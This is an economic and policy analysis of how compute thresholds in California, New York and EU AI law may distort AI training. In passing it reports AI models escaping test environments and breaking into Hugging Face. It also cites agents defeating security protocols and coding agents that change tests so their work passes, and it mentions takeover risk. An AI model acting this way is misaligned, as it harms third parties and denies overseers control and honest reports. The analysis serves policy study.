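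A utility earns its return on every dollar of capital, so the bias can affect every investment. A compute threshold instead creates what economists call a notch, a single point at which costs jump. Taking a training run past 10^26 operations can add millions of dollars in compliance costs, but extending it further adds no more. A company planning 5 × 10^26 operations therefore saves no compliance costs by trimming its run to 4 × 10^26. Any distortion should appear mainly in runs that would have ended slightly above the threshold.

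A regulated utility can recover the cost of extra capital from its customers if its commission approves the spending. No regulator sets an AI developer's prices to cover its costs, so an inefficient mix of inputs reduces the developer's own profit. The developer will therefore stay below the compute threshold only if doing so costs less than meeting the duties that apply above it.

### The cost of staying below the threshold

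A simple model shows when that happens. Let capability depend equally on training compute, C, and on everything else, X, such as researchers and data:

capability = A × C^0.5 × X^0.5

A stands for the quality of the developer's methods. This is the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal exponents, so the cheapest plan spends half the budget on each input. If the developer divides its compute by a factor k, it must multiply the other inputs by k to keep the same capability. Its total cost becomes:

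total cost = original budget × (k + 1/k)/2

Suppose a developer's cheapest plan for a model costs $200 million, split evenly between compute and everything else, and uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The developer can stay just below a threshold of 10^26 by cutting compute spending to about $83 million and raising other spending to $120 million, which adds $3.3 million to the total. If the duties above the threshold cost $5 million, staying below it saves $1.7 million. The model is as capable and as dangerous as it would have been under the first plan, but the law no longer requires anyone to examine it.

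The extra cost is the budget multiplied by (k − 1)²/(2k). Because of the square, a small cut in compute adds almost nothing to the cost, but the cost rises quickly as the cut grows. The table shows how far above the threshold a developer's cheapest run can be before avoiding the threshold is no longer worth the extra cost. At 1.25, for example, the developer avoids the threshold only if its cheapest run would use no more than 1.25 times the permitted compute.

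| Cost of the duties | $200 million budget | $5 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| $5 million | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| $50 million | 2.00 | 1.15 |

The largest models are far outside these ranges. Leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes. Cutting a model's compute tenfold to get below 10^26, without losing capability, would multiply its total cost by about five. A company with a $5 billion project would spend another $20 billion to avoid duties that cost $5 million.

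Such a project would rarely come near 10^26 operations. Epoch AI converts operations to dollars by multiplying the chip-hours a run needs by the hourly price. With chips like Nvidia's H800 running at 25 percent of their top speed and costing $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $225 million. The $2.5 billion of compute in the larger project would buy about eleven times as many operations.

Only medium-sized developers, and large ones training their smaller models, therefore have a real choice. Even a large developer may save little by keeping a new model below the threshold. If it has already trained another model above 10^26 operations, it still needs a safety framework in California and avoids only the reports on the new model.

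The model holds capability fixed. A developer willing to sell a slightly weaker product could also get below the threshold that way, so the true ranges could be somewhat wider. The weaker product would usually be a little less dangerous, though.

### Published estimates of the duties' cost

The $5 million figure is only an illustration, and published estimates are lower. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the European rules for general-purpose models. It assumed five extra staff working for three months or more on internal tests, plus outside tests, documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the total was about €1 million, or 0.42 percent of the investment in building it. For one trained with 10^26, it was about €1.4 million.

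In the model above, a cost of 0.42 percent makes avoidance worthwhile for a developer that would otherwise use up to 1.10 times the threshold. The range is narrower if capability depends more on compute than on other inputs. The Future Society attributes about four fifths of the investment at 10^25 FLOP to chips, other hardware and energy. If capability depends on compute in the same proportion, the limit falls to about 1.05 times the threshold, because the developer needs far more of the other inputs to make up for each cut in compute.

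In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read New York's RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between about $210,000 and $560,000.

These figures could be much too low. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and language models have no record of what companies actually spent. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* also compares official estimates with answers from language models. For a California regulation on risk assessments, officials expected 120 hours of work in the first year, while two models estimated 400 to 580. Even if The Future Society's estimate for 10^25 were five times too low, the true figure would be about €5 million, so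 the illustration leaves room for a large error.

The European and American duties also overlap. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, companies that sign Europe's Code of Practice must write a safety and security framework, and the American state laws require a similar document. A developer that sells in Europe will have done much of this work after passing 10^25, so crossing 10^26 adds only part of the cost of complying with the state laws.

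Neither estimate includes a delayed or blocked release, which could easily matter more than the paperwork. A company with a $200 million budget would halve its training compute to avoid a review that it expected to cost $50 million in sales.

### What can replace training compute

These results assume an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the duties cost $5 million and the budget is $200 million, the limit would be 1.16 times the threshold at an elasticity of 0.5, and 1.41 times at an elasticity of 2. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the elasticity for AI, but developers have several substitutes for compute.

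Developers can find algorithms that get more from each operation, or improve the training data by removing errors and paying experts to write examples. They can let the finished model reason for longer before it answers. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

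Reasoning training replaces pretraining but still uses training compute, though it can improve a model greatly with few operations. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o1, which had little reasoning training, scored 77 percent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, although o1 also spent longer on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10 to 71 percent on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

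Developers have since relied on this stage much more. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models, including the GPT-5 series, to further training on the same base model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model.

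The saving shrinks as the reinforcement learning stage grows. In pretraining a model learns something from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens to learn whether one answer was right. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* therefore casts doubt on how far reinforcement learning can replace pretraining. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less fully. Epoch AI's cost formula assumes that chips run at 5 to 20 percent of top speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent in pretraining. At the midpoints, a dollar buys half as many operations in reinforcement learning, so a developer that moves money there from pretraining lowers its operation count without spending less.

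The drawback of longer reasoning, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out, is that a developer pays for it with every use, whereas it can spread the cost of training over all its users. If longer reasoning adds a tenth of a cent to each answer, 5 billion answers add $5 million, which cancels the saving on duties. Longer reasoning therefore suits a specialised product with few customers better than a popular chatbot.

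Most of these changes do little for safety. A model that reaches the same abilities through a better algorithm is just as dangerous. Longer reasoning can make a model just as useful to an attacker, although a company that runs the model itself can limit or monitor requests that use a lot of computing power. Distillation may increase the danger, because a small model that retains a dangerous ability is cheaper for criminals to run.

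Risk falls when a developer stays under the threshold by building a model that lacks the dangerous ability. A developer could train a legal assistant on selected legal texts instead of the whole internet, or distil only a large model's skill at translation. Either product would use less compute and have little knowledge of virology. Risk also falls when a developer accepts a generally weaker model. A regulator would have to test the finished model to tell these cases from ones where the developer reached the same dangerous ability with less compute.

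### Why saving compute does not prove distortion

Developers would look for most of these savings without any law, as Dean Ball argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2024. He contrasted compute thresholds with American banking rules based on size. Banks generally want to grow, so they have a reason to cross a size threshold, but compute is a cost that every company wants to reduce.

Cutting costs usually motivates developers much more than the threshold does. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Cutting that by 1 percent would save about $100 million, or about twenty times the cost of the duties in the example. Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important tests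 within 18 months. Developers trained models of that size with far less than 10^25 operations, so a desire to avoid safety duties can't explain the improvement.

Heim and Koessler likewise distinguish gradual efficiency gains from active circumvention. The cost model above predicts that circumvention will leave more runs than expected just below the threshold and fewer than expected just above it, whereas generally better methods would affect runs of every size.

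### Counting more of the compute

Legislators can make a compute threshold harder to avoid by counting every stage of training. California counts every stage and any later modifications, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also include the compute used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

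Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning typically added only about 1 percent to it and developers repeat fine-tuning so often that measuring it each time seemed impractical. That argument no longer works for models like Composer 1.5, where pretraining accounts for less than half of the compute.

Counting more kinds of compute also causes problems. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, which makes distillation an easy way to stay below the threshold. If the Commission included that compute, a tiny model distilled from a very large one would always be above the threshold, however little it could do. The guidelines also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible training data, so a developer near the threshold could lower its count by publishing its data. They sensibly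 exclude safety tests, since a developer might otherwise run fewer of them to stay below the threshold.

The count is also imprecise, as the Commission accepts a developer's best estimate if it is accurate to within 30 percent. A run reported as 9.9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used almost 1.3 × 10^25. That margin is wider than the range of compute in which a developer with a $200 million budget would redesign its run to avoid $5 million of duties. Such a developer may find it easier to choose favourable assumptions for its estimate, which it must document, than to redesign the run.

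### The one-third rule for modified models

A company can also avoid a large training run by starting from someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 2 × 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of the European threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

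The Commission made the limit relative because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning is exempt. This exemption protects the many small companies that adapt models for their own customers, but the rule also misses modifications that change a model a lot with little compute. For example, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only a fifth as much compute as its pretraining, so another company could have given the model the same training without reaching the limit.

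The rule also creates a second notch. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and an unrelated company could add 2.9 × 10^24, just under a third as many. The total would be nearly 1.2 × 10^25, but neither company would have crossed its own limit. This works only if the second company acts independently, because the Commission counts work done on the first company's behalf as part of the same model. The one-third figure is also only an indication, and the Commission can still designate the model. A lower fraction would catch more of these cases but would burden more small companies.

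### Exempting weak models

A rebuttable presumption, like the one in the EU AI Act, reduces what a developer gains from staying below the threshold, because a developer above it can argue for an exemption. The guidelines let the developer support its case with actual or forecast test results, but they put the burden of proof on the developer, and its duties continue until the Commission accepts the argument. Safeguards don't count as grounds for an exemption, so the developer has to show that the model lacks the relevant capabilities or otherwise poses no systemic risk.

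How well exemptions work depends on whether developers can predict the Commission's decision. The developer in the earlier example could avoid the threshold for $3.3 million. If preparing a case for exemption costs $1 million and is certain to succeed quickly, the developer will cross the threshold and apply. If the case has only an even chance, the developer expects to pay $1 million plus half of the $5 million in duties, or $3.5 million, so staying below the threshold is cheaper. Clear criteria would therefore reduce distortion even if the Commission granted no more exemptions than it does now, but they would also show developers which tests to fail deliberately to get an exemption.

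### Moving the threshold

Regular updates can keep a threshold from covering ordinary models, but governments disagree about when to make them. France and Germany wanted the European threshold raised to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the European Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

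Updating the threshold moves the notch but doesn't remove it, and developers that expect the change might postpone a training run until it takes effect. Frequent updates make this worse, because companies book chips months in advance and need to know which rules will apply.

Later versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As chips became cheaper, $100 million would buy more operations, so the effective threshold would rise without a vote. But chip prices don't measure danger. Better algorithms could give a $90 million model the abilities that had worried legislators in a $100 million one, and the rule would still not cover it.

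### Duties that rise gradually

Legislators could instead shrink the jump in cost at the threshold. If duties cost nothing at 10^26 operations and rose steadily to $5 million at 5 × 10^26, the developer planning 1.2 × 10^26 would face a cost of $250,000. It would trim its compute by less than 1 percent, compared with 17 percent under the single threshold. However, every developer in the range would have a slight reason to use less compute, including those that a single threshold would not have affected.

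Real duties usually come in steps, but a few steps reduce waste only modestly. Splitting the $5 million between two thresholds lowers the limit for avoidance from 1.25 to 1.17 at each. More runs are close to a threshold, but each developer changes its plans by less. If planned runs are spread evenly around both thresholds, total waste falls by about 30 percent.

The revenue tests in California and New York already reduce the jump at the compute threshold for start-ups, but not for large companies. The two states' tests are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

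Testing is the easiest duty to increase gradually. A developer could run a cheap automated test at 10^25 operations, add expert testers at 3 × 10^25 and pay for a trial with human teams at 10^26. A licence is much harder to divide into steps, because officials either allow a release or block it.

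## Evidence that firms change to stay under a threshold

If developers are avoiding a compute threshold, more training runs than expected should end just below it and fewer just above. Economists call such a cluster bunching, and they have found it in several industries where a rule starts to apply at a fixed number. AI developers publish too little for anyone to run the same test on them. The public evidence shows that California's threshold misses some of the most capable models, but it doesn't show that any developer changed a training run because of the law.

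### How economists detect bunching

Suppose a rule applies to firms with 50 or more employees. Economists count the firms of each size and draw a smooth curve through the counts well away from 50, to estimate what the numbers near 50 would have been without the rule. If the curve predicts 230 firms with 49 employees and there are 400, about 170 firms have probably stayed at 49 to avoid the rule. A shortage of firms with 50 to 60 employees would support this, because those are the sizes the 170 firms would otherwise have reached.

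The shortage also helps to measure what the rule costs firms. A firm that would have grown to 58 employees gives up more profit by stopping at 49 than one that would have grown to 51. If firms that would have grown to 58 are the largest that stop at 49, the rule costs them about as much as the profit they lose by stopping there.

The smooth curve is still a guess about how firms would be distributed without the threshold, which nobody has observed. The evidence is stronger when legislators move a threshold and the cluster of firms just below it moves too.

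People may have a reason to avoid a rule even when they don't cluster below its threshold. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied income tax in Pakistan, where earning slightly more could raise the tax rate on a person's whole income and leave them with less money. Many taxpayers bunched below these points, but most of those just above them stayed there, even though they would have taken home more by earning less.

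### French firms with 49 employees

A French company that reached 50 employees used to have to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow a more expensive procedure for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined company records from 1995 to 2007 and found roughly two and a half times as many firms with 49 employees as with 50.

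Firms just below the threshold were also unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if some could have grown but chose not to. The economists estimated that the duties were as costly to firms as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. These estimates leave out whatever workers gained from the councils and committees.

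Some of the bunching may have come from firms reporting fewer workers than they had. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010, *Économie et Statistique*) found much weaker signs of bunching in social security records than in tax files, where companies reported their own headcount.

A French employer can offer overtime or buy machinery instead of hiring, and an AI developer can buy better data instead of using more computing power. Both also have some freedom in how they count workers or operations. But an employer can stop hiring at any time, whereas a developer plans a large training run months ahead. Many of the French duties also cost more with each extra worker, so they affected firms far above the threshold too. The cost of testing a model, by contrast, barely depends on whether its developer used 2 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^26 operations to train it.

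### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan sets lower fuel economy targets for heavier cars, and the targets change in steps. Under the standards for 2015, a car weighing 1,195 kilograms had to travel 18.7 kilometres on a litre of fuel. One extra kilogram lowered the target by 8 percent, to 17.2 kilometres.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied cars sold from 2001 to 2013 and found that their weights clustered just above the points at which the target dropped. When the government introduced a new set of steps, the clusters moved to the new weights. It's hard to think of an engineering reason for that. They estimated that manufacturers made about 10 percent of cars heavier in response to the rules, by an average of 110 kilograms. Because heavier cars do more harm to other people in crashes, they estimated that the added weight cost society about $1 billion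 a year.

This is a clear distortion, since the extra weight saved no fuel and made the roads more dangerous. It also shows that manufacturers will redesign a complicated product around a number in a regulation if the change is cheap enough. Like carmakers adjusting weight, AI developers can adjust training compute by small amounts. But the carmakers had much more practice, because they sold hundreds of car models under rules with many thresholds, while a developer may release only a few AI models a year near a single threshold.

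### Chips that Nvidia designed for export limits

The closest example to AI training involves the chips developers use for it. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 for arithmetic. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so it scored 4,992.

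Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but slower links to other chips. It later made a version of its next chip, the H100, with slower links too. Officials removed the link-speed test in October 2023 and tightened the limits on arithmetic. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score was just below a new limit of 2,400.

| Chip | Arithmetic score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) |
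|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 |
| H800, for China | about 15,800 | 400 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 |

The first redesign, the H800, left Chinese developers with most of what the rule was meant to deny them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication and make up for the slower links. The second rule did reduce what Nvidia sold for training, since the H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. But the rule didn't limit memory speed, and Nvidia made the H20 read its own memory faster than the H100 could, which helps a finished model answer users quickly.

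A company that designs a product to fit just under a limit risks losing its investment when the limit moves. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. Officials partly reversed the decision that summer.

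Nvidia's case shows that a leading technology company can respond to a technical threshold within weeks, but it had far more at stake than developers do in California. China had provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue, and Nvidia could not sell the original chips there without a licence. It could also make a weaker chip for one country and keep selling the better one elsewhere. A developer usually trains one model for every market, so cutting a training run short to avoid California's law would weaken its product everywhere.

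These cases suggest that developers will avoid a threshold if they can do so cheaply, as the carmakers could, or if crossing it would mean losing a large market. SB 53 rarely creates either condition for a leading developer. A law that required government approval for every model above 10^26 operations could easily create the second.

### Claude models below 10^26 operations

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X on 4 December 2026 that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, and considerably less for some, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, adds that he thinks outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. According to *backslashN's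 Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving out a stage of training that California counts.

McCandlish did not say which models he meant. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, replied to backslashN that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26, while the larger Mythos and Fable models could be above it. He had previously guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series.

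This is strong evidence of poor coverage. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on each new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it requires no report on some of the models that advanced the frontier. Anthropic remains a covered developer as long as it has trained at least one model above that threshold. A new company that trained as efficiently could build a model as capable as those Claude models without becoming a covered developer.

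California's legislators accepted some of this risk. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes they made to SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. They excluded models below the compute threshold and removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

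McCandlish's statement is much weaker evidence of distortion. If Anthropic had been avoiding the threshold, its models should have used just under 10^26 operations. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations gets no more legal relief than one trained with 9.9 × 10^25, so the models that used "considerably less" probably did so for other reasons. Anthropic also had little to gain from keeping those models under the threshold, because it would still need a safety framework for its larger ones.

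A company staying under a threshold to avoid scrutiny would also be unlikely to announce that its best models fall below it. McCandlish says publishing this information puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. He also defends Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, although he expects it to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because Anthropic trains more efficiently. He can't be sure of that, since he doesn't have the rivals' figures. The proposal also doesn't prove how Anthropic planned its earlier runs, because a company can respond to a law and later decide that the law should be stricter.

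Developers had begun to rely less on pretraining before California passed SB 53. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, and noted that major companies were turning to methods such as longer reasoning. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it could get more improvement from further training on a smaller model. That is an ordinary commercial reason, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before Newsom signed the law.

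### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. No California rule required any of these disclosures, Constantin reports, and the public learned of the OpenAI hack because the company chose to reveal it. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho.

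SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

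The hack fits the ordinary meaning of losing control of a model, but nobody died or was injured, and it fell far short of the scale of a catastrophe as the law defines it. The last category comes closest to fitting because it requires no physical harm, but escaping from a test environment is not enough to meet it. The models would also have to have deceived OpenAI and shown a greater risk of catastrophe.

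According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone had kept the incident outside the law. That could be a second reason, because these categories cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not published compute figures for the two models. But even if both models had been far above the threshold, a break-in that injured nobody would still have failed the first three tests, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have been enough to make OpenAI report the hack.

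OpenAI's own proposal focuses on the kind of incident and the stage of development. The company asked California to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the break-in even if nobody was injured. OpenAI also wants stronger protections to stop models from getting around a developer's internal security.

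Newsom ordered a review in September, the month after OpenAI made its proposal. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols, and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. The review produced *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency published in November after consulting outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California's summary, its recommendations include wider incident reporting and independent testing that starts during training. If wider reporting included break-ins that injure nobody, it would address the main reason the law did not cover the hack. Testing during training would cover unreleased models, like the two OpenAI models that escaped.

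The recommendations also call for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies. If that means every company, whatever its training compute, the standards would have no compute threshold to avoid. They would also put new duties on small companies that SB 53 does not cover now. The state could keep those duties light for small companies, or apply the more expensive duties only above a threshold, which would restore some incentive to stay below it.

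The hack is therefore evidence of gaps in the rules' coverage, mostly in how they define an incident. It is not evidence that the rules distort developers' incentives, because OpenAI was already a covered developer and nobody has suggested that it trained the two models differently to avoid reporting a break-in.

### The search for bunching among AI models

No developer is publicly known to have changed a training run, a release or its reported figures to stay under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's database is the best public source for a statistical search for such changes, but it is not good enough. Few of the estimates in the list described earlier are precise, and only two are above 10^26, so there is almost nothing to compare above the American threshold. The list also ends in mid-2025, before SB 53 became law.

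Errors in the estimates would hide bunching even in a longer list. In the earlier example of a $200 million budget, developers gained from avoiding the threshold only if their training run would otherwise have used up to 1.25 times the threshold, and Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are typically off by a larger factor than that. If McCandlish's statement applies to the Opus models that Nesov has in mind, Nesov's earlier guess was at least three times too high.

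Some models fall a little below the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B comes to about 7.8 × 10^24. But both companies had released models of nearly the same size in 2023, before European legislators agreed on the threshold. Meta also trained Llama 3.1 405B with almost four times the threshold amount of compute and published the figures, which it would probably not have done if it had wanted to avoid the rule.

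Round numbers can also be mistaken for a response to a threshold. The start-up Inflection AI announced in November 2023 that it had trained Inflection-2 with about 10^25 FLOP. That matches the European threshold, but legislators did not agree on it until the following month.

Companies have certainly changed releases because of European law. Meta's September 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 denied people and companies based in the EU the versions that could interpret images, after Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable. The restriction can't have been a way to stay under the 10^25 threshold, because Meta had built the smaller of these versions, with only 11 billion parameters, on a model trained with less than a tenth of that computing power.

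### Data that could reveal avoidance

Even perfect figures would provide little evidence at first, because so few models come near the threshold. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about 22 models would fall between 10^26 and 10^27 by the end of 2026. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about two would exceed the threshold by 25 percent or less. If developers ignored the threshold, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding no models in that range, so finding none would be weak evidence that developers had kept models below the threshold.

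The forecast implies about 54 models between 10^26 and 10^27 by the end of 2028, about five of them in the narrow range. The probability of finding none in that range by chance would be less than 1 percent. But if other companies train as efficiently as Anthropic, fewer models will be that large and the test will take longer to become useful.

The European Commission is well placed to collect the figures. The AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and give the figure to the Commission's AI Office on request, even for models below 10^25. Officials could use these figures to count models on both sides of the threshold. They would need to check them against records of chip use, since the French example suggests that companies may stay under a threshold more by adjusting what they report than by changing what they do. The Commission's 30 percent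 margin of error would also have to be narrower for this purpose.

Researchers could then compare companies that face different costs. California's duties are heavier for large developers, so those planning runs close to 10^26 should be more likely to avoid the threshold deliberately. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, any cluster of training runs that the law had caused just below 10^26 should gradually disappear, as the clusters of Japanese cars did when the weight steps moved.

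The models' abilities would provide another check. A developer that cuts compute to avoid a law will spend more on data and research to compensate. Its model should then be unusually capable for the compute used, just as French firms with just under 50 employees are unusually productive. Models well below the threshold should not show this pattern. Loss curves like those Kaplan published could help, if developers released them with the exact compute for each model.

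Only a company's own plans can show why it stopped training a particular model just below a threshold. A company that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations might have run out of money, found that more training was no longer worthwhile, or followed a lawyer's advice. Investigators would need to know how long the company had booked its chips for, how much improvement it expected from continuing, and whether staff had compared the cost of a longer run with the cost of the legal duties.

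## Rules that require safety spending or cap research compute

Most compute thresholds only determine which developers must test and report. Some proposals go further and regulate how a company divides its resources. They would require a minimum share for safety or cap the share for research that makes models more capable.

### Minimum spending on safety

In 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on research into controlling AI much smarter than people, over four years. The following year Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites both as forerunners of current proposals.

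OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20 percent. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips.

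A legal minimum would be harder to ignore, but like the rules behind the Averch–Johnson effect, it would reward a company for using more of an input. If a third of research spending had to go to safety, each dollar that counted as safety would let a company spend two dollars on other research. This would give the company a reason to increase the spending that counts as safety, whether or not that spending lowers risk.

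Suppose a company spends $900 million a year on research, including $60 million on safety. The quota requires $300 million for safety, so the company is $240 million short. If it can relabel $150 million of existing work as safety research, it has to move only $90 million from other projects. The company will probably move that money to safety work that also improves its products, because that costs it least. It also has little reason to economise, because if its staff find a way to run $20 million of safety tests for $10 million, it must spend the other $10 million on something else that counts.

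The quota could still do some good. The $90 million of new work is more than the company's original safety budget, and some of it would probably reduce risk. But the official figures would show safety spending at five times its original level, when it had actually risen to two and a half times that level.

A quota measured in compute would also favour safety research that uses a lot of chips. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the company's caveat that the figure doesn't measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. If a law required 20 percent, Anthropic might run millions of automated test conversations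 even if a few researchers would learn more by studying one model closely.

### Research that improves both safety and capability

AI coding agents sometimes cheat when asked to repair a program so that it passes its tests, by changing the tests. Suppose a company uses a million chip-hours to find such cases and train its model to stop. This is safety research, because a model that deceives the people checking its work is dangerous, but it is also capability research, because customers want an agent that actually repairs their programs.

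A company has the same reason to call this work safety research whether the law sets a minimum for safety or a maximum for capability research. The labels are also rough. Gan notes that Anthropic's 6 percent estimate relied on best-effort labels and that the company plans its compute as a single pool. Those labels had no legal consequences, but under a quota they would determine whether the company had broken the law.

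*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to avoid judging each project's purpose. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for "transparent" safety work. Auditors would check that they published all the code and results from the safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve its models would have to either break the publication rule or give the improvements to its rivals. But some safety research, such as new ways to get past a model's safeguards, is dangerous to publish, so the proposal would depend heavily on the exceptions.

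### Limiting capability research on purpose

Lifland and colleagues work with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy. They wrote a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing means delaying when AI reaches a given capability level.

In November the group published a more specific plan. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors verify the figures, and that companies then move compute away from capability research. They give an example of a company before and after the change:

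| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Automated checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does little for capability, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", in which recursive self-improvement sharply accelerates progress. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They think a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, so governments would have to use the time to put more lasting rules in place.

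This cap is meant to reduce capability research, whereas if a company trains less just to avoid the paperwork tied to a compute threshold, that is a side effect. Larsen and Dean argue that any policy that slows AI must either reduce an input, such as compute or labour, or make companies use their inputs less efficiently.

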